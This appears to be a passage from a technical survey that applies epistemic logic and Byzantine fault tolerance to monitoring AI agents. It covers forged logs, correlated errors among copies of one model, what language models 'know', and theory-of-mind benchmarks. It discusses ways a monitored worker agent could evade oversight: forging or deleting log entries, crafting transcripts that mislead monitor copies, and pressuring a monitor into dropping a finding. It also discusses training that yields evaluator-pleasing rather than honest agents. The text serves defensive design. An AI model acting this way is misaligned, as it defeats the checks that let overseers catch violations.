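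Designers may also want to keep the worker from knowing whether a run is a test or real use. They have to test whether the worker lacks such knowledge and cannot assume it. They also have to test what the monitor can learn about the worker, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

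## When some agents may be faulty or untruthful

The original log could miss a violation, but it never contained a false entry. Crashes don't add false information either, because a crashed agent only stops sending messages. As Kuznets explains, every message that arrives in such a system is still one that the protocol called for, so the recipient can draw the usual conclusions from it. The recipient can't safely do this if an agent can report something it never saw. Computer scientists call an agent *Byzantine* if it may deviate from its protocol in any way, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals, some of whom may be traitors.

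Suppose the worker can write false entries in the log, perhaps to cause so many false alarms that people stop responding to them. The model then needs the fourth world, $s_4$, with an entry and no violation. At $s_1$ the monitor still reads an entry, but $l$ no longer implies $f$, so the monitor does not know $f$, even if the worker never touches the log. The monitor knows only that if nobody forged the entry, there was a violation. If the worker could only delete entries, an entry would still prove $f$, since the model already allowed for missing ones. A designer who wants to prevent wrongful halts should therefore protect the log against forgery first. Protecting it against deletion helps the monitor catch more violations.

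### When an agent's own record may be false

The monitor itself may be faulty. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that may break their protocols and have false memories. A fault can make an agent record an event that never happened, or record a different action from the one it performed. At most $t$ agents become faulty in any run. If $t$ is at least 1, an agent that can suffer these faults never knows that any event took place or that it is correct.

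The proof uses the philosophers' thought experiment of a brain in a vat, whose experiences are all artificial. For any record the monitor might have, there is a run in which the other agents do nothing and a fault writes that record into the monitor's memory. Only one agent is faulty in that run, so the model includes that run. The monitor has the same local state there as in the actual run, so it cannot know that anything in its record happened, even if no agent is actually faulty. *The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) shows that perfectly synchronised clocks do not help.

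The monitor still knows what its record contains. If the record includes an action that its protocol did not allow at that point, the monitor also knows that it is faulty. But it can't learn from its record that it is correct, because a faulty monitor could also produce a flawless record.

The result depends on two strong assumptions: faults can write anything into the monitor's record, and the other agents can stay inactive for any length of time. If hardware protects part of the monitor's memory, the designer can leave out the runs in which that part contains false information, and the proof no longer applies to that part.

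### Acting on belief

By Moses's principle, a monitor that may halt the worker only if $f$ needs $K_mf$, which it can now never have. But no rule can bind a faulty monitor anyway, so the designer should require only that a *correct* monitor halt the worker only if $f$. For this rule the monitor needs belief, which Kuznets defines as knowledge conditional on the agent's own correctness:

$$B_m f = K_m(\mathit{correct}_m \to f).$$

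The proof of Moses's principle carries over if one considers only the situations in which the monitor is correct.

Whatever a correct agent believes in this sense is true. Rules about what an agent may do based on its own observations therefore still hold with $B$ in place of $K$, as long as they apply only to correct agents. A rule such as "nobody ever halts an innocent worker" does not hold, because a faulty monitor can halt anyone. To enforce it, the designer has to limit what the monitor can do.

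Belief accounts only for the agent's own faults, not those of other agents. In the example with forged entries, the monitor does not even believe $f$ when it sees an entry, because it still considers $s_4$ possible, and at $s_4$ the monitor is correct and $f$ is false.

Under this definition, a monitor that knows it is faulty believes both that there was a violation and that there was none, because "if I am correct, there was a violation" and "if I am correct, there was none" are both trivially true. A program that tests only for belief would then require the monitor to both halt the worker and clear it. The designer should add a separate instruction for this case, such as to stop and notify a person.

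In these models an agent is "correct" only if it has had no faults so far, so a faulty agent can never become correct again. A designer who wants to restart a compromised monitor with a clean memory needs a model that allows repair. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) provides one by adding events, in the style of dynamic epistemic logic, that make a faulty agent correct again.

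### Common belief among the non-faulty agents

In simultaneous consensus, which Alpturer and colleagues studied with the model checker MCK, the non-faulty agents must decide together on a value that some agent started with. This takes a form of common knowledge, but no agent needs to know who belongs to the group, or even whether it belongs itself. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) writes $N$ for the set of agents that are in fact non-faulty, which differs from run to run, and defines:

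- $B_i\varphi = K_i(i \in N \to \varphi)$, which is belief as before,
- $EB_N\varphi$, which is true if every agent in $N$ believes $\varphi$,
- $CB_N\varphi$, common belief, which is true if $EB_N\varphi$, $EB_NEB_N\varphi$ and so on are all true.

In the drawing of dots and lines, a line now joins two situations only if some agent is non-faulty in both and cannot tell them apart. Ordinary common knowledge would be too strong a requirement, because a non-faulty agent may be unable to rule out a situation in which it is faulty and decides alone. It may therefore not know that the others are deciding with it.

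Whenever the non-faulty agents decide on a value $v$, they have common belief that they are all doing so. The argument is the same as for the generals, except that each agent considers only the situations in which it is non-faulty. They also have common belief that some agent started with $v$, since they can decide on $v$ only if one did.

It is also sufficient, so the knowledge-based program for this problem uses it as its test. An agent decides once it believes that the non-faulty agents have common belief that some agent started with $v$. If one non-faulty agent believes this, it is true, and whenever a group has common belief, every member believes that the group has it. All the non-faulty agents therefore pass the test at the same moment and for the same values.

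$N$ can be defined as the agents that never fail or as those that have not failed yet, and an agent that will crash tomorrow counts as non-faulty today only under the second definition. Van der Meyden proves that, for crashes and lost messages, the requirement and the test have the same meaning under both definitions. If two agents have worked properly so far, neither can rule out a run in which both always will.

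Protocols derived from the test are also fast. Earlier research mostly assumed that agents send each other everything they know, which can make their states grow exponentially. Van der Meyden considers agents that exchange less. If their messages do not reveal which value they have decided on, any protocol that uses the same messages and is faster than the derived one in some run must be slower in another. Under stronger assumptions, including that messages reveal nothing about the agents' actions, the derived protocol is at least as fast as any other in every run.

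Without those stronger assumptions, it may not be. An agent that discovers it is faulty believes everything, so it passes the test and decides at once. In van der Meyden's counterexample, the non-faulty agents could sometimes decide sooner if the faulty agent continued as if it were not faulty, because they would then learn more from its messages.

Early crashes can speed up agreement. Suppose at most four of ten agents can crash. The agents may then need five rounds to be sure that one passed without a new crash. If three agents visibly crash in the first round, only one more can crash, so three rounds are enough. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a protocol called SendWaste. Its agents send each other a single number, an estimate of how many crashes have been "wasted" in this way, while agents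 in the fastest known protocol send lists of crashed agents. Agents using SendWaste decide at most one round later than agents using the fastest known protocol.

Despite the word "Byzantine" in the problem's name, SendWaste handles only crashes. Van der Meyden's test applies to a wider range of faults, but it requires even faulty agents to follow the program, which a malicious agent would not do.

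### What another agent's message conveys

If the monitor may lie, its report of $f$ does not show that there was a violation, or even that the monitor believes there was one. Kuznets works out what it does show. If the monitor is correct, it sent the report only because it believes $f$. If it is faulty, it could have sent anything. The content of the report is therefore

$$H_m f = \mathit{correct}_m \to B_m f,$$

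which Kuznets calls *hope*. A coordinator that receives the report has $B_cH_mf$: if the coordinator is correct, then the monitor either believes $f$ or is faulty. The outer operator is $B$ because the coordinator's memory of receiving the report could itself be false.

The coordinator's rule for resuming the work is harder to satisfy when the monitor may be faulty. The rule used to require $K_cK_m\neg f$, which one message from the monitor was enough to establish. Now a message clearing the worker gives the coordinator only $B_cH_m\neg f$, which is compatible with $f$, so the coordinator must not resume the work on that message alone.

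The recipient learns so little from a message because a faulty sender might do *anything*. A sender that always lies would be as informative as one that never does. Kuznets uses a puzzle by Raymond Smullyan in which everyone on an island either always tells the truth or always lies. Islander $a$ says of itself and $b$, "At least one of us two is a knave," meaning a liar. If $a$ were a liar, the statement would be true, which is impossible. So $a$ is truthful and $b$ is the liar. Kuznets generalises hope to an operator called *creed*, which lets the recipient interpret a message separately for each type of agent that may have sent it.

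Kuznets and colleagues show that when reports pass through several agents, a correct agent can believe that an event occurred only if a chain of messages connects the event to that agent, and each sender in the chain was still correct when it sent its message. Otherwise, faulty agents could have sent the same messages even if the event had not occurred. One such chain may not be enough, because the recipient doesn't know which agents are faulty. Every run that the recipient cannot rule out must contain such a chain.

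### Counting matching reports

The usual remedy is to collect several reports. If at most $t$ agents are faulty and $t+1$ different agents report $f$, at least one of those agents is correct. A correct agent reports only what it believes, and its beliefs are true, so $f$ is true. With only $t$ reports, all of them could come from faulty agents and be false.

This lets the designer fix the forged-log problem. Suppose three machines each keep a log of the worker's actions, and the worker can tamper with at most one of them, so $t = 1$. If two logs record a violation, it must have occurred, because at least one of the records is genuine. If the untouched logs also never miss a violation, every violation appears in at least two logs, so a correct monitor that finds fewer than two records can clear the worker. In general, if up to $t$ faulty reporters may stay silent, the designer needs $2t+1$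 reporters that all see the violation to guarantee $t+1$ reports.

Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, extend the rule to reports that other agents relay. The extended rule depends on the number of chains that have no agent in common. Three reports that pass through the same relay count as one, since a faulty relay could have made up all three. Their version applies to facts that stay true once they become true, such as "the worker has exceeded its permission", because a message may arrive long after its sender observed the fact.

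An agent needs fewer reports once it has identified some of the faulty agents. If $t = 2$ and one faulty agent is already known, two reports that avoid that agent are enough. Schlögl and Schmid give three ways to identify a faulty agent:

- It sends a message that no correct agent could ever send, such as a history that contradicts one it sent earlier.
- It reports that it is faulty. If the report is false, then a correct agent would not have sent it, so the agent is faulty either way.
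- Enough other agents report that it is faulty.

Finding a faulty agent this way lowers the number of reports needed to identify the next one, so the algorithm repeats the search until it finds no more.

If too few reports arrive, the coordinator may still guess correctly, but it should not act as if it knew. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that sometimes make errors when passing on each other's secrets. An agent can have the correct value of a secret without knowing that it is correct.

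### Copies of one model

The number $t$ depends on whether agents fail independently, although independence is not part of the rule. Suppose three copies of one language model each read a transcript of the worker's actions and report whether there was a violation. A copy that misreads the transcript counts as faulty because its report is false. The designer assumes that at most one copy is wrong and acts on two matching reports.

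If the copies have identical weights and instructions, read the same text and do not sample at random, they will give the same answer, so either all three are right or all three are wrong. "At most one copy is faulty" then means that no copy is ever faulty, which the designer wanted to avoid assuming. If the model can be wrong at all, $t$ is 3, and no number of matching reports from these three copies is enough.

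Suppose each copy is wrong about 5% of the time. Random sampling or different instructions may make the copies differ, but the copies may still share some errors.

| How the errors arise | Probability that at least two of three copies are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% |
| 1% of transcripts mislead every copy, and each copy independently errs on 4% of the rest | 1.5% |
| Always together | 5% |

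In the middle row, adding copies can remove almost all of the independent errors, but the total never falls below 1%. Even this figure assumes that the worker does not tailor its transcripts to the monitors. A worker that discovers how to mislead one copy can use the same method on all of them whenever it breaks the rule.

The designer can fix the rule by listing which groups of agents could be faulty together. Matching reports then establish a fact if no listed group contains all the agents that sent them, because at least one of those agents must be correct. When any $t$ agents could be faulty together, this is the $t+1$ rule. Suppose the list has two groups, one made up of the three copies and the other containing only an ordinary program that checks file permissions. Matching reports from all three copies don't establish the fact, but matching reports from one copy and the program do.

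The designer cannot derive this list from the logic. Two different models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and a language model and an ordinary program may both rely on a log that the worker can alter. Each agent's error rate does not show whether agents fail together, since it is 5% in every row of the table. The designer has to measure how often the agents are wrong on the *same* cases, including cases constructed to mislead them.

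## What could count as knowledge in a neural network

A language model's error rate measures how often it is wrong, but not what it knows in a given situation. To apply the definition of knowledge, a designer needs a local state for each agent, a dependable link between that state and the agent's actions, and the set of possible runs. If the agent is an ordinary program, the designer can get these from its code and a description of its surroundings. A trained network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read code, so the designer has to decide what to use instead.

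### Choosing the local state

A language model receives a text, its *context*, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed, and the *activations* are the intermediate results of the calculation. Before answering, many models also write reasoning that becomes part of their context but that users and other agents do not see. The designer could count any of these as the local state.

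Suppose the monitor is a language model and the log entries are codes. At some companies the code E7 means that the worker exceeded its permission, and at others it means a routine backup. At this company it means a violation. The developers trained the monitor on its own company's manual, which is correct but is not in the monitor's context. An hour ago the monitor read an E7 entry and noted this in its hidden reasoning. Its software has since deleted the log from the context to save space, but kept the note. The monitor writes such a note only after reading an E7 entry. The set of runs includes both kinds of company, with and without an E7 entry.

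| Local state | Knows there was an E7 entry | Knows E7 means a violation | Knows *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible context | No | No | No |
| Visible context and hidden reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Weights | No | Yes | No |
| Context, hidden reasoning and weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activations that determine the next action | Needs measurement | Needs measurement | Needs measurement |

The network calculates its activations from the text and the weights, so the activations can contain less information than those two together, but not more. If the activations that determine the monitor's next action are the same whatever E7 means, the monitor does not know *f* in this sense, even though its text and weights together are enough to establish whether *f* is true.

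The table would change if the designer had modelled only this one company. E7 would then mean a violation in every run, and the monitor would count as knowing this however the designer defined its local state, even if its training had never covered the code. Modelling so narrowly makes it easy to credit a learned agent with knowledge that nobody has checked.

So far, an agent's local state has meant the information available to it when it chooses an action. For a language model, this suggests the whole context, including the hidden reasoning, plus the weights if they differ between runs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) supports including the hidden reasoning. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, branched off separate continuations from the same point, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. These beliefs changed appreciably during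 the reasoning, so two instances of one model with the same visible context can be in different states.

### Sampling and the set of runs

A model that samples its output may act differently in the same local state, but its whole context and weights determine the probability of each action. That is enough for the probabilistic versions of Moses's principle to apply.

The visible context does not even determine the probability of *f* when the monitor acts. Suppose, as before, that violations occur in 10% of runs and the log records 90% of them, and that every entry corresponds to a violation. Once the software has deleted the log, the visible context is the same in every run, so the probability of *f* given that context is 0.1. Yet a monitor that halts the worker exactly when its hidden reasoning mentions an entry is always right when it halts the worker. By Zamir and Moses's equation, the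 monitor's average belief in *f* when it acts should equal the share of halts that are right, but the belief is 0.1 and the share is 1. The equation fails because their theorem assumes that the action is independent of *f* given the local state, whereas here the hidden reasoning depends on *f* and affects the action.

The set of runs is harder to define, because designers normally generate it from the agents' protocols, and a network has no written protocol. Sampling also gives every possible text some probability unless the software cuts off unlikely options, so there is a run in which the monitor reports a violation after reading an empty log. A coordinator that receives the report cannot rule out that run, so it does not know *f*, however rare such reports are. This does not affect the monitor's own knowledge of *f*, which depends on how entries get into the log and not on what the monitor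 writes.

A designer can restore the coordinator's knowledge with an ordinary program that blocks any report with no entry. The designer can instead leave the unlikely runs out of the model, but then every conclusion about knowledge is only as reliable as the assumption that those runs won't happen.

### Information without inference

Suppose the worker's context contains two reliable notices, one that the security team has revoked all keys issued before March and another that key 17 was issued in February. The worker then uses key 17.

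Here *old* stands for "key 17 dates from before March" and *revoked* for "the team has revoked key 17". The worker knows *old* and knows *old* → *revoked*, so by closure under consequence it also knows *revoked*. This is correct in the information-based sense even though the worker never drew the conclusion, because in every possible run with these two notices the key is no longer valid.

Under the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. Logicians call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. Better reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. An agent that sees a very large number "knows" its prime factors, because they are the same in every possible world, even if no feasible computation would find them.

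Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured a related failure in 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. The models were tested on proofs in a small formal language that a program can check line by line. They often wrote an invalid step that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own. Even the strongest models did this. A network's judgement of an inference can therefore depend on where the inference appears, as well as on its logical form.

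### Three ways to limit what an agent knows

Logicians have proposed several narrower notions of knowledge. Write $X_a\varphi$ for "agent $a$ explicitly knows $\varphi$", and keep $K_a$ for the information-based notion.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness logic (1988) adds a set $\mathcal{A}_a(s)$ of the formulas that agent $a$ is aware of at world $s$:

$$M,s \models X_a\varphi \text{ if and only if } M,s \models K_a\varphi \text{ and } \varphi \in \mathcal{A}_a(s).$$

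If the worker is aware of both notices but not of *revoked*, it does not explicitly know that the key is invalid. This describes the failure but does not predict it, because the awareness set can contain any formulas. Without restrictions on that set, truth is the only one of the four S5 principles that still holds for $X_a$.

A common restriction is that an agent is aware of exactly those formulas whose basic facts it is aware of. This suits an agent that lacks a concept. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which William III of England could consider whether to avoid a war with France, but not whether to avoid a nuclear war. The restriction does not help with the key, because the worker there has the concepts but has missed an inference. Under the restriction, a worker that is aware of *old* → *revoked*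 is also aware of *revoked*, and so explicitly knows it. The paper's logic has the same result, because an agent that grasps what a statement is about also grasps what its parts are about.

*Algorithmic knowledge*, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced in 1994, gives each agent an algorithm $A_a$. It takes a formula and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Then

$$M,s \models X_a\varphi \text{ if and only if } A_a \text{ returns "Yes" for } \varphi \text{ in } a\text{'s local state at } s.$$

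The algorithm is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only when $K_a\varphi$ is true and "No" only when $K_a\varphi$ is false. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, illustrate this with a standard adversary from security protocol research. The adversary can take messages apart and decrypt those it has the key for, but it cannot break encryption. Its algorithm searches for a way to extract a message using only these operations, so a designer can work out exactly what the adversary explicitly knows.

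Nobody has such rules for a language model, but the model can serve as its own algorithm. The designer gives it the worker's context and asks whether key 17 is still valid. But the question changes the local state and may prompt the inference that the worker missed. A correct answer therefore shows that the worker can draw the conclusion when asked, but not that it would do so before using the key. The designer should also ask separately whether the key is no longer valid, since *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that the definition treats "No" and "?" alike.

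A third approach limits the number of reasoning steps. Kurt Konolige described an agent's beliefs in 1986 as whatever follows from a starting set by a fixed and possibly incomplete list of rules. To add a limit, let $B_0$ be the statements in the agent's context, and let $B_{k+1}$ be $B_k$ together with everything that follows from it by one application of a rule. An agent with depth $k$ explicitly knows the statements in $B_k$. Here *revoked* is in $B_1$ but not in $B_0$. If the notice named a batch of keys, and a separate list gave the batch's date, the conclusion would take another step. (This depth counts inferences, whereas the modal depth used in epistemic planning counts nested knowledge operators.)

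| Notion of explicit knowledge | Why the worker fails to know that the key is invalid | What the designer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | *revoked* is not in its awareness set | Which statements the agent takes into account in each situation |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Its algorithm does not return "Yes" | Whether the answers are sound, how often it returns "?", and whether it acts on them unprompted |
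| Limited steps | Its depth is 0 | Which rules it applies, and how many steps it takes before acting |

None of these measurements follows from the set of runs, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results suggest that a network may have no fixed list of rules or fixed depth. An agent that is unsure whether the key has been revoked needs another model. Halpern and Pucella show that adding awareness to a model does not change the laws of probability, so an agent certain that both notices are true would have to assign *revoked* a probability of 1. To let the agent assign 0.7, the designer can include *impossible worlds*, such as one where both notices are true and the key still works.

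### Which results still hold

The proof of Moses's principle makes no assumptions about how the agent reasons. Impossibility results based on it, such as the one for a monitor that sees only an empty log, therefore also apply to neural networks, as long as the local state includes everything that can influence the action.

Guarantees do not carry over to a learned monitor, because it may miss an entry that proves *f*. This also reduces what other agents know. When the monitor was a program that reported every entry, a coordinator that received no message knew that the log was empty. A learned monitor reports only the entries it detects, so the precondition for sending no message is $\neg X_mf$ instead of $\neg K_mf$. The world $(s_1,n)$, with an entry and no report, returns to the model, and the coordinator can no longer be certain from silence that the log is empty.

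Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish missing information from poor use of information. They call a variable *knowable* at a decision if any observation the agent might make there would leave only one possible value. Whether a player is offside is not knowable to a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. It is knowable to a referee with perfect linesmen, even if he discounts their reports because he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them.

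They also prove that if a variable is knowable, then in suitable environments any agent above some level of capability always guesses it correctly. This would restore the guarantee. But capability here means choosing the best policy under every change to the environment, and the designer cannot use the theorem to tell whether a particular network has reached the required level.

### Whether a language model has beliefs

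The narrower notions assume that the network has some stable state that produces the answer "Yes" and guides the network's behavior. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have such states and whether these states count as beliefs or knowledge.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out a strong sceptical argument before answering it. Tracks in the snow carry information about passing animals, but the snow has no knowledge of them. Even if a model's internal states go further and represent the world, they need not be beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false. The states of a model trained only to predict text have the function of predicting text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted text better.

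Their answer is that developers usually train a model further, and that rewarding truthful answers gives its states a new job. A false state is then defective, as a false belief is, and the model ought to be coherent. They define its degree of belief in a statement from the probabilities it gives to answers when asked whether the statement is true:

$$\mathrm{cr}(\varphi) = \frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent}) + P(\text{dissent})}.$$

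If the monitor would assent to *f* with probability 0.6, dissent with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.75. An agent that aims at truth has a reason to avoid incoherent degrees of belief. Suppose another monitor gives 0.6 to both *f* and $\neg f$. Its squared distance from the truth is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, whether *f* is true or false. Giving 0.5 to each would reduce this to 0.5 in both cases. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not work for a model that lies, which is the case a designer may worry about most.

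The sceptic can reply that human raters reward what they believe to be true, whether or not it is. Friedl and colleagues show that training may then produce an agent that always says what its evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one. Such an agent earns full reward wherever the evaluator is right, so this can happen if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training situations and training does not otherwise favour one capable agent over another.

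The behavioural evidence is mixed. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how a capable model answers related questions.

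Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether such commitments last. They argued with eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 about statements as basic as 2 + 2 = 4. They used only general doubts or social pressure, such as an appeal to trust between friends, and offered no evidence against the statements. For each commitment, they found conversations in which models withdrew or reversed it, although some newer models resisted for longer. They do not conclude that models have no beliefs. But a worker that can write to the monitor might persuade the monitor to give up *f* in the same way.

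A different account is based on mechanisms inside the network. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of *tacit knowledge*. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal mechanism produces all the outputs that the rule covers. Inputs with related meanings must share a feature that triggers this mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks fail this test because they represent "coffee" differently in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding replies that current language models give similar representations to words with similar meanings, and that this similarity is enough.

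The main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed a few of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to differently worded questions, which would not have happened if the model had memorised each sentence separately. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and accepts that "knowledge" may be the wrong word. The edited model uses the same kind of mechanism for a falsehood as for a truth, so tacit knowledge does not satisfy the truth principle. A coherent set of beliefs can also be false. Either account may help a designer find out what a monitor treats as true, but the designer can show that the monitor *knows* it only by comparing it with the possible runs.

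### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

Most users and many supervising programs see only the text that a model produces. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) ask whether a supervisor who sees only this text can distinguish an answer that has a basis from a plausible invention.

The argument begins with a model that sees only a question $q$, such as what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The study exists in one world but not in another. A model is honest if it gives the correct answer in the first world and abstains in the second, each with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Since the model sees the same question in both worlds, its probabilities of giving that answer and of abstaining are the same in both. For an honest model, these two probabilities would add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below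 ½, so no honest model exists in that case. This is Moses's principle again, applied to an agent that chooses at random.

Letting the model look up documents removes this obstacle, but the supervisor's limits create another. Mason and Anand assume that some invented answer would read the same in both worlds, and that checking it would take more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor therefore observes the same thing in both worlds, so it does not know whether the answer has a basis and has to give the same reward. Its feedback on these cases cannot teach the model to answer in one world and abstain in the other.

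The result does not cover answers that the supervisor can check in practice, or the possibility that a model generalises from those answers to the others. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues allows for such generalisation and establishes only that honesty is not certain. Adding judges does not help if each one reads only the previous judge's verdict, because no new information enters the chain, but a judge that goes back to the log can add some.

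A model's stated confidence may be misleading. In tests of four small open models, Mason and Anand found that stated confidence was higher for made-up answers than for correct ones. But Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities stated by highly capable models are fairly good measures of the beliefs behind their other answers. The two findings are compatible, partly because the models differ so much and partly because a model can accurately report a mistaken belief.

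A supervisor can do better if the provider also releases the probabilities that the model calculated while writing. Mason and Anand used these to measure how uncertain the model was at each step, and then to choose which answers to check. Out of 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, the four models handled 75.8% correctly without any checks. Checking the longest 30% of answers raised this to 87.6%, and checking the 30% selected by the new measure raised it to 90.2%. The measure fails on invented citations, which models generate with little uncertainty, and it does not distinguish an honest "I don't know" from a confident correct answer. It is also unclear whether the measure would still work on a model trained to defeat it.

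## How well language models reason about what others know

To know that the coordinator knows something, a monitor must draw conclusions about the coordinator's information. An ideal reasoner draws every conclusion that follows, but it takes experiments to find out whether a language model does. Researchers have tested this with puzzles, questions about stories, games and group tasks. Scores in this field go out of date quickly, so it matters which models produced them.

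### Puzzles with answers that a solver can check

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) generated ten-agent variants of the muddy children puzzle. A language model plays one of the agents and has to say whether it has the property in question, such as mud on its forehead. Three of the seven settings are famous from textbooks, and the rest are new. In one of the new settings, each gymnast gets a list of finalists with their own result missing.

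When every agent sees all the others, a formula gives the answer. Suppose that $k$ agents are muddy and someone announces that at least $q$ are, where $q$ is at least 1. The muddy agents learn their own state in round

$$s = |k-q| + 1,$$

and the clean ones learn theirs a round later. This is because each round in which nobody knows raises the minimum by one. After $r$ such rounds, it is common knowledge that at least $q+r$ agents are muddy. In round $s$ the minimum has reached $k$. A muddy agent sees only $k-1$ others with mud, so it must be muddy too. With five muddy agents and an announcement of "at least three", this happens in round 3.

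The formula fails if agents see only some of the others. Suppose A sees only B, B sees only C, C sees only A, and all three know this. Only A and B are muddy, and someone announces that at least two agents are. According to the formula, A and B both know in round 1 that they are muddy. But A can't rule out that the muddy ones are B and C. B sees that C is clean, so B knows at once that it is muddy. A knows that it is muddy only after hearing B's answer, from which it can infer that B saw a clean face.

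Gabay and colleagues wrote a solver for such cases. It starts with every world consistent with the announcement and, after each round, deletes those in which the agents would have answered differently. In their partial-view puzzles, at least eight of the ten agents have the property, so the solver starts with only 56 worlds. They asked about round 3, the earliest round that requires reasoning about what agents conclude from each other's conclusions.

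| Model | Sees all others, famous setting | Sees all others, new setting | Sees some others, famous setting | Sees some others, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The scores are macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the puzzles where "yes" is right and those where "no" is right. Perfect answers score 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. A model that often answers "I don't know" can score lower, because that answer is always wrong in the rounds tested.

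Changing a puzzle's setting made little difference when each agent could see all the others, but when agents had only partial views, even the best model did only slightly better than chance. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match a puzzle to a familiar pattern instead of tracking what each agent knows. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because partial-view puzzles require eliminating possible worlds, which is much more work than the subtraction that solves the full-view ones. GPT-5's results are more suggestive. It did worse on partial-view puzzles in famous settings than on logically identical puzzles in new settings, perhaps because it reproduced the famous puzzle's answer. GPT-5-nano, however, did better in the famous settings.

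Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46 and 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, so Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers has to guess, which may explain these scores. The models also couldn't use tools. An agent that can write and run code could write the solver, so the results apply only to unaided reasoning.

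### Separating a belief from a fact

The puzzles contain no mistaken agents, but *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can report a belief that they consider false. Its benchmark, KaBLE, turns 1,000 sentences, half of them true, into 13,000 questions. In one task the user writes "I believe that $p$. Do I believe that $p$?" The answer is always yes. Fifteen models of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 era answered correctly 92.1% of the time when $p$ was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief was James's instead of the user's, they were right 80.7% of the time. The models also applied the truth principle (whatever is known is true) inconsistently, often failing to infer that $p$ is true from the fact that James knows that Mary knows that $p$.

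In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, repeating the user's question with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

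The models seem to make these errors because they tend to judge whether the claim is true instead of reporting the belief. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of the passages checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those passages led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then instructed the models not to fact-check, which raised accuracy on false claims with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" from 48 to 81%. Requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37%. This suggests that the models can often report the belief when told not to check the claim.

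An agent with this habit gives wrong answers exactly when another agent is mistaken. A coordinator that should find out whether the monitor believes the worker is innocent may instead report whether the worker is innocent. The designer can ask about the belief and the fact in separate questions, and forbid fact-checking only in the question about the belief. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models or longer conversations, where this remedy may work less well.

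### Following nested beliefs through a story

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other minds *theory of mind*, and they often test it with stories about false beliefs. For example, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and then Mary moves it to the table. Mary thinks that John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. The Hi-ToM benchmark contains stories like this, with questions that nest up to four beliefs.

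In dynamic epistemic logic, each sentence of such a story is an event that only the people present notice. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, used this to improve small models without retraining them:

1. They generated 20,000 examples, and a simulator used the product update to compute the relevant belief after every sentence.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each example. The simulator's results showed which steps were right.
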